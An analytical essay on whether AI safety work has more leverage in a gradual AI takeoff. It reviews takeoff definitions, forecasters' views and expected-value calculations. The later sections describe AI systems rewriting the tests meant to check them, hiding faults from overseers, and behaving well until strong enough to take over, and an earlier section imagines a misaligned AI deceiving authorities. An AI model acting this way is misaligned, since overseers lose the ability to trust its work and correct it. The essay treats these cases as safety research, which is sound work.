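# The case that AI safety work has the most leverage in a gradual takeoff

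## What a gradual takeoff is and who expects one

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Its researchers have limited time and money, and they disagree about which futures to prepare for. One argument for setting priorities is that a given amount of extra safety work would improve the outcome more if AI gained power gradually, with weaker systems transforming the economy and politics before the strongest systems existed, than if overwhelmingly powerful AI appeared with little before it. The reason given is that people in a gradual takeoff could see trouble coming and still have time to act on it.

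The argument combines several authors' views. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given the best-known defence of the forecast that takeoff will be gradual, but one can accept his forecast and still reject the conclusions others draw from it.

### Takeoff, misalignment and prosaic alignment

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defined it in roughly these words in a note for the research group AI Impacts, and added that the criteria for saying one has occurred are generally ambiguous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers used the same words differently. In 2020 Matthew Barnett catalogued the definitions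 in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, because he had often found that people arguing for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant something quite different from what he had supposed.

The danger is mostly *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition, on which a misaligned AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. One of its examples is a system that confidently gives answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that the system knows are wrong. The plan separates misalignment from misuse, where a person directs the AI to do harm, and from mistakes, as when an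 AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is a particular worry during takeoff because supervising a system gets harder as its abilities outgrow those of its overseers.

*Prosaic alignment* is research on aligning AI that people build with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. "Prosaic" describes the technology, not the difficulty of the problem. If the decisive system will be a larger, better-trained descendant of current models, researchers can experiment on current models now. Shah and colleagues plan on that basis, assuming that large-scale learning and search will continue to drive progress. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that engineers could add to the existing training process at short notice.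 Prosaic alignment fits well with gradual takeoff, since experiments on today's models tell researchers more about later models when each step between them is small. But neither implies the other. For example, a system built with familiar methods could still cross some threshold abruptly.

### Christiano's output test

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" defined gradual takeoff, which he called "slow", in measurable terms. As Kokotajlo quotes the definition, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

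World output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If output grows at a constant annual rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. This gives the following rates.

| Years for output to double | Average growth per year |
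|---|---|
| 25 (about the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 100% |

So a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years in which the world economy grows by an average of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the present pace, before the first year in which it doubles. Growth need not be steady over the four years. If it runs at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, output rises by a factor of 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.45, or about 2.01, and the takeoff counts as slow even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If growth instead runs at 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, output rises by a factor of only 1.52, and a doubling in the fifth year would make the takeoff fast. The economy accelerates wildly in both cases, so it would be a mistake to put too much weight on whether a scenario counts as slow or fast.

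Kokotajlo checked whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. He searched estimates of gross world product for times when the economy doubled in *n* years without having earlier doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. He found two apparent cases, both before the Industrial Revolution, which was slow by this measure. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records from that period are sparse.

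The label "slow takeoff" has caused much confusion. Christiano's slow takeoff lasts years, not decades, which puts it in Bostrom's "moderate" class; he has likened it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers think "slow" refers to calendar time, when it is meant to convey smoothness. On this account, a smooth takeoff might even be faster than an abrupt one, because useful AI speeds up AI development from early on.

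Christiano's essay made the related point that, on his view, AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, thought this framing was disingenuous. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and the debate that followed, he replied that the impact comes "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People who expect slow takeoffs usually expect the large impacts to come later, counting from today.

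### Continuity, duration and visible effects

"Gradual" is a better word than "slow", but it still runs together three properties that can come apart.

Shah and colleagues rely on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. They explicitly do not assume any limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time. They also find it plausible that AI will automate research and development, producing more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which would automate still more research. The inputs would then surge. Capability could rise with them without jumping and still leave very little time to notice a problem and react.

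In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson measures a takeoff's duration from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that closing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That essay compares the result to Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at about the same height but the slope is still dangerously steep.

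Takeoffs also differ in whether weaker systems visibly change the economy before the decisive ones arrive. Christiano's test applies most directly to this property.

Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence a scenario that has continuity but lacks the other two. In this scenario, AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers, including AI research. AI systems build successively better AI systems, and within months the latest are unfathomably superhuman. Their cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Outside the AI companies, batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would not improve much while the software was advancing. The superhuman system would only afterwards, over months, weeks or days, create technologies that human researchers would have needed centuries to reach.

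Cotra calls this a classic fast takeoff, which seems right, because smooth progress is of little use to a government that cannot see it or has only a few weeks to respond. On the view she labels "slow", AI has to automate the physical side of its own production before the feedback takes hold, so physical signs appear before AI can fully replace scientists. Even on this view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

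For an argument about priorities, *gradual takeoff* has to mean a takeoff in which slightly weaker systems come first and have slightly smaller effects on the world. Continuity alone is not enough. Such a takeoff may last only a few years. In a *fast takeoff*, the decisive system arrives either with little transformative AI before it or within days to months.

### Why economic output may be the wrong measure

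In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the event that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that GDP growth doesn't track it. This point could come when an AI seizes power, but it could also come when someone deploys the system, when its training ends, or years earlier. It will probably be a stretch of time rather than a single day.

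Kokotajlo reasons that faster growth and the point of no return each follow from AI capabilities after a lag, but the relevant capabilities and the lags may differ. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide therefore has to show that both match, and he gives several reasons why they might not. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. An unaligned system might need to do even less. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, when many respected people were already telling them so.

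Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

Christiano's test can also err in the other direction, by classifying a takeoff as slow when people had little useful warning. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But because it is so expensive, it transforms the economy only slowly, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. In a companion scenario, people have years of warnings, widespread alarm and many competing AI systems, yet new technology takes so long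 to spread that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%.

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that people care about in the period before the point of no return. These are smaller failures to learn from, wide awareness of the risk, diverse AI systems, capabilities spread over many projects, and a world already made strange by new technology. They are much harder to measure than output, but much more relevant to the argument about priorities, which depends on whether people can still act when the signs appear. Kokotajlo claims only that there is a good chance the point of no return will come first and that growth is a noisy guide, which seems right.

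### Who expects what

Christiano is the leading defender of gradual takeoff, though according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He expects that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Rohin Shah is on the same side, but he and his DeepMind colleagues commit only to progress being continuous, not to how much calendar time it will need. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also leans towards gradual takeoff.

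In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says he mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. He grants that any decisive system will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with most of the technology must have a sizeable share of the impact. He also thinks regulation would keep much of a precursor's effect out of the economic statistics. He says an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when design time is no longer what delays vaccines.

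### What a gradual takeoff is supposed to offer

If Christiano's side is right, safety researchers could learn from failures. Shah and colleagues write that, with approximate continuity, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and detect assumptions that break only as capabilities rise. They can also plan for the next few increases in scale and leave arbitrarily powerful systems for later. In a fast takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, researchers have to develop the necessary theory in advance, without any trial and error.

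A gradual takeoff would also bring more decision points, when a company or government can still change whether or how it builds or uses more capable AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and that people should give up some time before takeoff to get more during it. The drawback, Astral Codex Ten notes, is that although there are many opportunities to affect events, political and economic competition shapes the result and nobody can steer the whole process.

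The remaining advantage is that AI systems too weak to be decisive may still be strong enough to do safety research. Shah and colleagues expect that human researchers may at some point become obsolete, and that each generation of aligned AI would then have to help align the next. They add that the helper must be aligned, because restrictions that stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm do not make it try its best to align its successor.

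## How to compare the value of safety work across takeoff scenarios

Even if a gradual takeoff is safer, extra safety work may not achieve more in it, because a safer scenario leaves less risk for that work to remove. Setting priorities therefore requires some way of comparing what the same effort would achieve in different scenarios, in addition to the advantages above.

### Four numbers for each scenario

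Take a safety project and a list of ways in which takeoff might go. For each scenario *s*, write down four numbers:

- *p*, the probability that this scenario is the real one
- *r*, the default risk, meaning the chance of an AI catastrophe in that scenario if nobody carries out the project
- *t*, the tractability, meaning the share of that risk that the project removes
- *v*, the value of the future if the world avoids the catastrophe, on a scale where 1 is some fixed good outcome

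The expected value of the project is then the sum over scenarios

V = Σ *p* × *r* × *t* × *v*.

For example, a project that removes 1% of a 20% risk makes catastrophe less likely by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying by *v* gives the value of that reduction, and multiplying by *p* accounts for the chance that the scenario never happens. The project's *leverage* in that scenario is *r* × *t* × *v*, which leaves out *p*.

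Christiano reasoned similarly in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He estimated how much of the future's expected value humanity loses by failing at alignment, then multiplied that by how strongly the loss responds to effort. He guessed that the failure makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and thought the loss might fall to 5% if enough people understood the problem and had a good theory of it. Few people were working on it, so he thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement, which is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or about 1 part in 20,000 of the value of the future.

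He seems to have meant something like a career, because he goes on to describe a thousand people working full time for 20 years to halve the risk. On that reading, a year of one person's work is worth about 1 part in 400,000.

Christiano called his numbers "very made up" and said that he would give different ones if asked again. The 10% covers only misalignment in his narrow sense. It also combines *r* with *v*, since he thinks that an unaligned AI might not destroy everything of value. Most importantly, he gave one figure for all takeoffs, so the estimate supports the claim that alignment work is worthwhile, but not the claim that it is worth more if takeoff is gradual. He said that a thousand people could halve the risk because almost no one cares about the problem, which shows how much of the payoff can come from neglect.

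### A worked example

The numbers in this table only illustrate how the terms interact. The probabilities are close to the odds Christiano has given, but the risks and shares have no source. The value of the future is set to 1 in both scenarios.

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Default risk | 15% | 60% |
| Share of the risk removed | 2% | 0.5% |
| Leverage (risk × share) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
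| Expected gain (probability × leverage) | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |

The project is worth 0.0030 in total, and 70% of that comes from gradual takeoff. Probability times default risk is 0.105 for gradual takeoff and 0.18 for fast takeoff. Gradual takeoff therefore contributes more of the value if the project removes more than about 1.7 times (0.18/0.105) as large a share of the risk there as in fast takeoff. In the table, it removes four times as large a share.

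But the leverage is the same in both columns, and gradual takeoff contributes more only because it is more likely. To have more leverage in a gradual takeoff, in the strict sense, the project would have to remove over four times as large a share of the risk, because the default risk is a quarter as large. The factor of 1.7 is enough for deciding what to work on, but the claim that safety work has the most leverage in a gradual takeoff requires the factor of four. People who make the argument don't always notice which claim they have defended.

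If the project instead removes 1% of the risk in either scenario, the expected gains are 0.00105 for gradual takeoff and 0.0018 for fast takeoff. Here the relative safety of gradual takeoff counts against working on it, because it leaves less risk to remove. If gradual takeoff carried no risk at all, safety work aimed at it would have no value.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), for example, makes a claim about *r* alone. He writes that the problems he describes are worse when progress is relatively fast, though he is scared even if people have several years. Someone could agree with this and still have no view on where an extra researcher would do the most good.

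The supposed advantages of gradual takeoff can lower the default risk or raise *t*, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a weaker AI system causes a serious accident and a government responds by restricting the next generation. If the government would have done this without any safety project, the accident lowers the default risk. If it acts only because researchers had already built a test showing that the next generation has the same fault, the accident makes their project more effective and so raises *t*. The case for working on gradual takeoff depends on there being many situations of the second kind.

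### Why a crowd of later researchers may reverse the ranking

The example leaves out everyone else who might work on the problem. In August 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued for the Global Priorities Project that early safety research should generally focus on fast takeoff scenarios, even though they thought a slow takeoff much more desirable. They defined takeoff as the period between AI near human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts months, weeks or days.

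They expected that in a slow takeoff, worry about AI would spread well beyond the people who already had it. Once the danger looked imminent, society might support safety work as strongly as it supports work on climate change, or more so. This could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as everyone had done before. Some research has to be done in sequence, so a large group that starts late is not a perfect substitute for a small group that starts early. But they thought the quantity of good work would probably more than make up for this, and that a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

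The later researchers would also understand much better what kind of AI they were facing, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could make the later work several times more valuable. So early researchers would contribute a tiny part of the total, and some of their work would turn out to address the wrong problem. In a fast takeoff, nobody else arrives in time, so most of the safety work that will ever exist is done beforehand, and an extra unit of that early work is much more valuable.

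Extra safety work adds less when many people are already doing it, and how much less depends on how quickly returns diminish. A commenter on the essay asked whether the argument assumed something about the difficulty of alignment, since the chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve, on which early efforts achieve little and those in the middle achieve most. The reply was that no argument about the difficulty seemed very robust, so it made sense to spread one's beliefs over a broad range of difficulties. An S-shaped curve is then plausible if effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but an extra unit of effort probably has more impact towards the left of the curve, where less total effort has been made, than in the middle.

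For example, suppose you think the problem is as likely to need between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 then adds the same chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, but it takes ten times as many researcher-years, so each one is worth a tenth as much on average. The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total.

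In the example, if a gradual takeoff has 100 times as much total effort, the share of the risk that the project removes there drops from 2% to 0.02%. The expected gain drops from 0.0021 to 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.0002 = 0.000021. The expected gain from a fast takeoff is still 0.0009, now about 43 times larger.

The ranking would still reverse, making the project worth more in a fast takeoff, if gradual takeoff brought only two and a half times as much effort. It would also reverse with a hundred times as much effort if returns fell less steeply, with the value of an extra unit falling only with the square root of total effort. The hundredfold increase would then divide that value by ten, and the project would be worth 0.0009 in a fast takeoff and 0.00021 in a gradual one.

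Believing that fast takeoff is unlikely also doesn't help the case for gradual takeoff much. Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that AI systems improving their successors probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably". If a hundred times as many people work on safety in a gradual takeoff and returns fall proportionally, the probability of a fast takeoff in the example would have to drop to about 1% before safety work aimed at a gradual takeoff was equally valuable.

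This is a serious problem for the argument about priorities. The advantages of gradual takeoff are largely available to everybody, and if everybody uses them, an extra person working today matters less. But the figure of "hundreds of times" was a guess made in 2014, with climate change as the main comparison. The effect also depends on what the additional people would work on. Buck Shlegeris's *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) predicts that in a slow takeoff industry will do lots of alignment work, because many of the problems will show up in ordinary AI products. He advises researchers to look ahead for the parts that industry will leave undone. A hundredfold increase in work on making chatbots follow instructions would not make an extra person's work on a problem that companies ignore matter any less.

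### Early work that makes later work more productive

So far the example has treated early and later work as interchangeable, but some early work makes later workers better at their jobs. Having many later workers does not dilute the value of that early work in the same way.

Suppose researchers would do 100 units of safety work in total. One project adds one unit directly. Another of the same size makes all 100 units 1% more productive, which is also worth one unit, so the two are equally good. If many more researchers join and the total rises to 10,000 units, the direct project still adds one unit, but the productivity project adds 100. Each unit is now worth a hundredth of what it was, so the direct project loses 99% of its value and the productivity project keeps all of it.

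The same point follows from the assumption about returns. If what matters is the logarithm of effective work, and effective work is the number of units *E* times their productivity *m*, then

ln(*m* × *E*) = ln *m* + ln *E*.

Raising *m* by 1% has the same effect whether *E* is large or small. In the example, a project that did this would still remove 2% of the risk in a gradual takeoff and yield 0.0021, compared with 0.0009 from direct work in a fast takeoff. It would yield more than that direct work as long as it raised the productivity of later work by more than about 0.43%. The same project would probably achieve less in a fast takeoff than in a gradual one, because little work would come after it.

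Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), published a month before his essay with Cotton-Barratt, helps to explain which early work stays valuable after many more people join the field. It compares work done now with the same amount of work done decades later. Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another risk was more pressing, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools have since made it easy. He found it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

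Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is choosing a field's direction, which Ord calls course setting, because it helps to find out that the direction is wrong before thousands of people have followed it. Training is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years to use it, and something similar is true of improving an organisation. Work can also increase the labour available later. An hour spent building a movement might produce 100 hours of work by other people, at least until the movement has reached those who are easiest to interest. Ord thought early work of these kinds could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

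He was less sure about research that needs many stages done in order. Some results have to be in place before anyone can start on the next ones, so even a large workforce can't do all the stages at once. This is a reason to begin early, but he did not know how many years early, and the examples he had seen in business involved a couple of years at most.

Ord's multipliers are rough judgements from a time when expert surveys gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and he was thinking of a gap of 25 to 35 years. If transformative AI arrives much sooner, research done today has less time to go out of date and a new movement has less time to grow, so both effects are smaller. They don't disappear, though, and they support a division of labour found in both 2014 pieces. Direct research done long in advance is useful mainly if few researchers join the field later, while work that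 shapes, equips or enlarges the field is useful mainly if many do.

This reply is weaker if later researchers would soon have made the same improvement, because the early project then only brings it forward. In the example, if they would have made it halfway through the later work, the gain falls from 0.0021 to about 0.00105, barely more than the gain from direct work for a fast takeoff. Establishing which early work would improve later work, and for how long, requires detailed argument about particular kinds of research.

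### What the saved future is worth

The worked example set *v* to 1 in both scenarios. That would be wrong if a world that avoids an AI takeover is more likely to waste its opportunities in one scenario than in the other.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to quantify this. It compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by the default value of the future without a takeover.

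Two contributors, whom the note calls Mia and Will, each estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding a takeover and on success in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
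| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Mia's and Will's estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of four or five, but the comparison depends on the ratio between the two timelines, and their ratios are much closer. The future is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 timeline by Mia's figures, and 1.54 times as much by Will's. So on Mia's figures, it makes sense to focus on 2027 only if you could reduce takeover risk by at least 1.29 times as many percentage points there as in 2035.

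These ratios compare timelines (when powerful AI arrives), not takeoff speeds, but Forethought expects later arrival and slower takeoff to go together. If each improvement in AI takes more time, money or effort, powerful AI arrives later and also develops more slowly once it is close. Faster feedback loops, such as AI improving its own software, are also likely to start before slower ones, such as AI expanding chip production. A slower takeoff would then give institutions more warning and a better chance of using AI to respond. Partly for this reason, one estimate behind the table puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22% on the 2027 timeline and 10% on the 2035 timeline.

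But the ratios can't simply stand in for takeoff speeds, because they also reflect the date of takeoff. Forethought expects takeoff to be even slower in the 2045 timeline, yet both contributors put the value of the future below their figures for 2035, at 0.14 and 0.043, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, particularly China's, to have more influence by then.

If we still apply the ratios to the worked example without the crowd, the tractability advantage that gradual takeoff needs falls from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3 using Mia's figures and 1.1 using Will's. This change could settle a close comparison, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold dilution from a crowd. The contributors also warn that they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day. They consider their general point, that the calculation should include the value of the future, more important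 than their numbers.

The comparison also depends on what someone can contribute. Forethought advises experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once to focus on shorter timelines, where a lack of skilled people will probably limit safety work more than a lack of money. It points funders towards 2035 instead, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027, with so little time to start organisations or train staff.

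Money can also grow in the meantime. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would be about 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years. And if takeoff is slower on the later timeline, funders may have more time to spend money on AI systems that do safety research at a human level. They could run as many copies as they could afford, without having to find and train each one.

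The scenario in which safety effort has the most leverage may depend on the kind of effort, because a researcher's extra year and a funder's extra million dollars have different values of *t* in the same scenario.

### Influencing how fast takeoff is

All of these calculations hold the probabilities fixed. A researcher can use them to decide what to do if the probability of a gradual takeoff is 0.7, but they leave out anything that might change that probability.

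Cotton-Barratt and Ord treated influencing the speed of takeoff as a separate goal, and wrote that people should generally push towards a slow takeoff whenever they had the chance. They thought people doing technical research could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because their early work would matter most in that case, but people choosing a strategic direction should not, because their choices might affect which kind of takeoff happens. They also thought safety researchers had absorbed the advice about research but had perhaps given too little weight to the advice about strategy.

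In the worked example, the world survives with probability 85% in a gradual takeoff and 40% in a fast one, a difference of 0.45. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to gradual therefore raises the overall probability of survival by 0.0045, which is more than the 0.0030 that the original project achieved across both scenarios. This comparison does not account for how hard it would be to move that percentage point, and it assumes that whatever slowed takeoff would leave the risk within each scenario unchanged.

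Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a conflict between the two goals is AI modelled closely on the brain. They thought such a system would be much harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal architecture, and so worse to have in a fast takeoff. But its opacity might also make it worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who took a fast takeoff for granted would therefore oppose brain-like AI, but might prefer it after considering its effect on the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly worried that stressing the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

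Later arguments about when to build advanced AI also treat takeoff speed as something people can change. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the case for the strategy in its title as its two authors understood it from OpenAI, though neither fully accepts it. The strategy is meant to let safety and governance work keep pace with AI. If it succeeded, the world would be safer even if each safety project then had less left to do. Someone who cares only about the leverage of their own research could end up wishing for a more dangerous world, which is a good reason to treat making the world safer and increasing that leverage as separate goals.

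### Planning for a hopeful world

People who think that a fast takeoff would almost certainly be fatal and that nothing they do would help may be tempted to skip this comparison, assume that takeoff will be gradual, and plan for that.

The formula gives this some support. If *t* is close to zero in a fast takeoff, that scenario adds almost nothing to the value of any project, however likely it is. But Christiano warned against similar reasoning in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's much more pessimistic account of the alignment problem. He wrote that some people who see little hope assume a specific, unlikely world in which alignment is easy. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, he argued, it will probably be easy in a different way than they predicted.

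The same can happen with gradual takeoff, because plans usually need other conditions too. A plan might need a visible accident, a government that responds to it and a company that complies. If each has an even chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the plan works in only one gradual takeoff in eight. The 2% in the example becomes 0.25%, and the expected gain falls to about 0.00026, even before more people join the work.

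Christiano's alternative is to maximise the *log odds* of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In practice, this means looking for improvements that help across many situations, so as to benefit from lucky breaks that nobody can foresee. In the example, the odds of survival are 85 to 15 in a gradual takeoff and 40 to 60 in a fast one. A project that multiplied the odds by 1.02 in both would raise the chance of survival by about 0.25 percentage points in the gradual takeoff and 0.48 in the fast one. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, the gains are about 0.0018 and 0.0014. The total, 0.0032, is slightly higher than for the original project, and it depends much less on having guessed the right kind of takeoff.

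Christiano says his own research focuses on cases where almost every factor goes against us, although he thinks a lot of the probability of survival comes from easier worlds. These positions are consistent because the chance of survival is different from how much extra work would raise it, and much of the survival in easier worlds would happen without that work.

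## Learning from the failures of weaker AI systems

A gradual takeoff appeals to technical researchers mainly because it would let them learn from the failures of weaker AI systems. How much this raises the value of extra safety work depends on which lessons companies would have learned without that work.

### From a failure to a lasting fix

For a failure to make later systems safer, five things have to happen:

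1. The problem appears in a system too weak to do irreversible harm.
2. Someone sees it.
3. Researchers identify its cause.
4. They find a fix.
5. The fix still works on stronger systems.

A model that is supposed to fix a faulty program might instead rewrite the test that checks the program. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The harm is small, and a programmer who reads the changes will notice. Researchers may then discover that training gave full marks to anything that passed the test, and change the scoring. This process has worked if later models, which could cheat more subtly, don't cheat.

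Learning from the failures of weaker systems can go wrong at any stage. Some problems may need abilities that only dangerous systems have. For example, only an AI that understands its own situation fairly well can plan to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. A weak system may also have a problem that nobody notices, because the system hides it or its overseers can't judge its work. Researchers may mistake deliberate concealment for ordinary incompetence. They may stop one form of cheating without removing the tendency to cheat, or find a real fix that the developer thinks is too expensive. A fix that works on every model so far may fail on a later one that understands how the fix works.

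Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, but fixes carry over to stronger systems only 30% of the time. These numbers are invented. The whole loop then works about 20% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.3). Raising one of the first four steps from 90% to 100% would add about 2 percentage points, while raising the chance that fixes carry over from 30% to 40% would add 6.6. If a ten-point improvement takes about the same effort at any step, extra effort helps most at the least reliable one.

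Developers can also try again after most failures. If a patch doesn't work on a chatbot, they can replace it, but they can't do that if the patch first fails in a system able to take over.

### Shah's case in 2019 and 2026

Rohin Shah has long relied on this loop. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he guessed there was a 90% chance that things would go well. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) described this as the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

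The claim in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) is narrower. It covers only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people in pursuit of other goals. "Without additional intervention" means without more help from longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future), and assumes all other AI researchers keep working. Shah called the figure extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for what other researchers thought.

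His main reason was that a gradual takeoff lets people correct AI systems as they go. Systems would probably first fail in ways that fall short of extinction, and he expected researchers to learn from these failures instead of hacking around the problem and redeploying. His example was fairness, which received a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

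Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had seen similar deception in an earlier, less harmful case. But he had no particular argument to rule out people mistaking it for an ordinary error. The fairness example doesn't help much, because it concerns a problem that no system was trying to hide. Shah said that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind.

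Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show that extra safety work has high leverage in a gradual takeoff. It is an estimate of how well the loop works without that extra work, so it is mostly evidence that the default risk is low.

Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He expects people to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. But he was more explicit that safety techniques have to keep working once AI systems cross the threshold of being powerful enough to take over. A system that knew where the threshold was could behave well until it had crossed it. Shah thinks researchers can still make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties,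 such as overseeing systems that are better than people at a task.

He takes little comfort from how well current models behave, because his worries were always about superhuman systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, and current models aren't like that. He is also unmoved by most examples of current models scheming, some of which look to him like role-play. He argues that developers train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is that models learn to grab reward within that time, not to pursue the long-term goals that would motivate a takeover. He grants that short-term deception might generalise to longer tasks.

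A reader of the transcript posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* objected that Shah expects AI to change a great deal but is reassured by features of current methods. Another reader replied that, by Shah's own account, his team looks between three months and five years ahead and might slow down, pause or go to governments if it isn't ready for what it sees coming. This is a reasonable answer, but it means Shah's optimism partly depends on a company being willing to stop.

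### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that people will have to align the first AI capable of killing everyone on the first attempt. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he thought human science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argued that the first dangerous AI will have to rely on early alignment methods comparable to sigmoids, which researchers used in neural networks for decades before a simpler component that worked better became popular.

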